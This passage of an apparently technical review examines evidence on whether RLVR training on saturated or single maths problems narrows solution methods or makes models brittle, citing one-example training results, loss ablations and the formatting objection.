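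Ordinary training on saturated problems barely changed how well the model recovered from a wrong start. The trained model lost 13.1 points after a wrong start, about one point more than the base model, and gained 16.5 after a right one, compared with 20.0 for the base model. It lost less after a wrong start than the model trained on medium-difficulty problems, which is evidence against saturated training making models much more brittle in this sense. However, the training had barely changed its benchmark scores either, so it may just have stayed close to the base model.

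The comparison is less exact because each model continued the openings of its own wrong answers, which differed between models. If a failure-prefix model tends to make its mistakes later in a solution, the first 30 percent of its wrong answers will contain fewer errors to recover from. Having every model continue the same set of openings would remove this uncertainty.

### Training on a single problem

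The strongest evidence against both claims comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one maths problem, and the model's test scores kept improving after it had learned to solve that problem almost every time.

To choose the problem, they trained the model on 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each varied during training. They then started again from the original model and filled every batch with 128 copies of one problem. With eight rollouts per copy, each step used 1,024 answers to the same question. The answer to the first problem they chose is a wind speed, with a reference value of 12.8, although 12.7 is more precise. The original model answered 12.8 only 6.3 percent of the time and 12.7 57.8 percent of the time. It could do most of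 the reasoning, but the checker accepted few of its answers, so the problem was far from saturated at the start.

In another run, they trained the model on a single geometry problem, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, compared with 35.9 percent after training on all 1,209 problems. In both single-problem runs, accuracy on the training problem levelled off before step 100, but the benchmark average kept rising. It gained 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

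Training on the geometry problem also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of non-mathematical reasoning questions, from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, whereas training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2 percent. Late in training, the model's answers to its training problem became long passages of multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate, so even this much repetition didn't make the model brittle on other problems.

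#### What kept changing the model

The learning signal hadn't disappeared completely. If the pass rate on the problem was 0.999, 64 percent of steps would still include at least one failure among the 1,024 answers. But the loss also included an entropy term, which encourages the model to spread probability over more tokens whether or not its answers are correct. Wang and colleagues removed and added terms to see which ones mattered, and report the best checkpoint for each benchmark:

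| Terms in the loss | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Policy gradient | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL and entropy | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Entropy only | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The policy gradient, which depends on the reward, accounts for most of the total improvement, but the entropy term seems to matter more after saturation. Without it, the model improved little after step 150, about when accuracy on the training problem reached its ceiling. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8. The continued improvement is therefore mostly evidence that extra exploration can help a model that has solved its training problem, and it doesn't show that the reward on a saturated problem continues to improve the model by itself.

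The row with no loss terms gives an idea of how noisy the scores are. That model shouldn't change, yet its best MATH-500 score is 3.8 points above the 36.0 percent reported for the base model. Picking the best of many checkpoints might explain part of the 3.4-point rise with the wind problem, but it is unlikely to explain the 9.9-point rise with the geometry problem.

#### The formatting objection

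Hiss and colleagues object that most of the improvement came from correcting answer format rather than from better reasoning. The untrained model often failed to end with a usable answer. In one example, it repeated the word "Highlight" and never answered. Wang and colleagues agree that format correction may explain most of the gain from some training problems, but say it also explains a large part of the gain from the full set. They argue that training on the wind problem brings a clear improvement beyond format correction.

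The runs without a useful reward support much of the objection. Twenty steps with only the entropy term raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0 to 63.4 percent, which is 27 of the 38 points the full method gained. Replacing the reference answer with a number the model could never guess gave 64.4 percent. These runs couldn't teach the model which answers were correct, so they probably made its existing abilities easier to use. Across all six benchmarks, though, the entropy term alone raised the average by only about 7 points, compared with 18 for full training on the geometry problem.

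Format correction also happens early. Training on one problem raised the model's MATH-500 score to 64.0 percent within 20 steps. Better formatting therefore has a harder time explaining the gains from training on the geometry problem, which continued for another 1,500 steps. Comparing the answers at steps 500 and 2,000 could settle this by showing whether the reasoning had become correct or the answers had only become readable.

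The results are less favourable for a model that already reasons at length. Training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the wind problem alone raised its MATH-500 score from 71.0 to 78.0 percent, but Kim and colleagues measured 83.5 percent for the same model before any further training. The two studies evidently tested it under different conditions, perhaps with different limits on answer length, and part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the conditions of the test.

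### Which claims have controlled evidence

There is controlled evidence that solutions narrow during RLVR. In Countdown, the same models were followed through training and their answers were compared with a complete list of solutions. The experiments with small classifiers show a mechanism that could cause the narrowing. For maths and code in ordinary language, the evidence is good but depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as a different method. Kim and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems with and without failure prefixes, which provides controlled evidence that the prefixes improve recovery.

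The evidence that saturation reduces the number of methods a model uses is mostly correlational. Pass rates rise during training while methods disappear, but much of the loss in Countdown came before the model was reliable. Yuan and colleagues varied the pass rate directly, but they measured pass@256 rather than the number of methods, and their algorithm reinforces groups in which every answer is correct. GRPO gets no advantage signal from those groups, so problems that the model always solves should cause little direct narrowing. Nearly solved problems are a more likely cause, because they still produce a few groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

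The evidence for brittleness is even weaker. The drop in performance on unfamiliar subjects varies with the model and the training data, and the most direct test of recovery found almost no harm from saturated problems. The single-problem runs show that a model can train repeatedly on one solved problem without getting worse elsewhere, at least with an entropy term.

Neither claim has been tested directly at frontier scale. The largest model whose methods were counted has 14 billion parameters, and the recovery test used one with 1.5 billion. Larger models may have more methods to lose, but they may also be better at choosing a suitable method for each problem, which would make a preference learned on easy problems less likely to spread to other problems.
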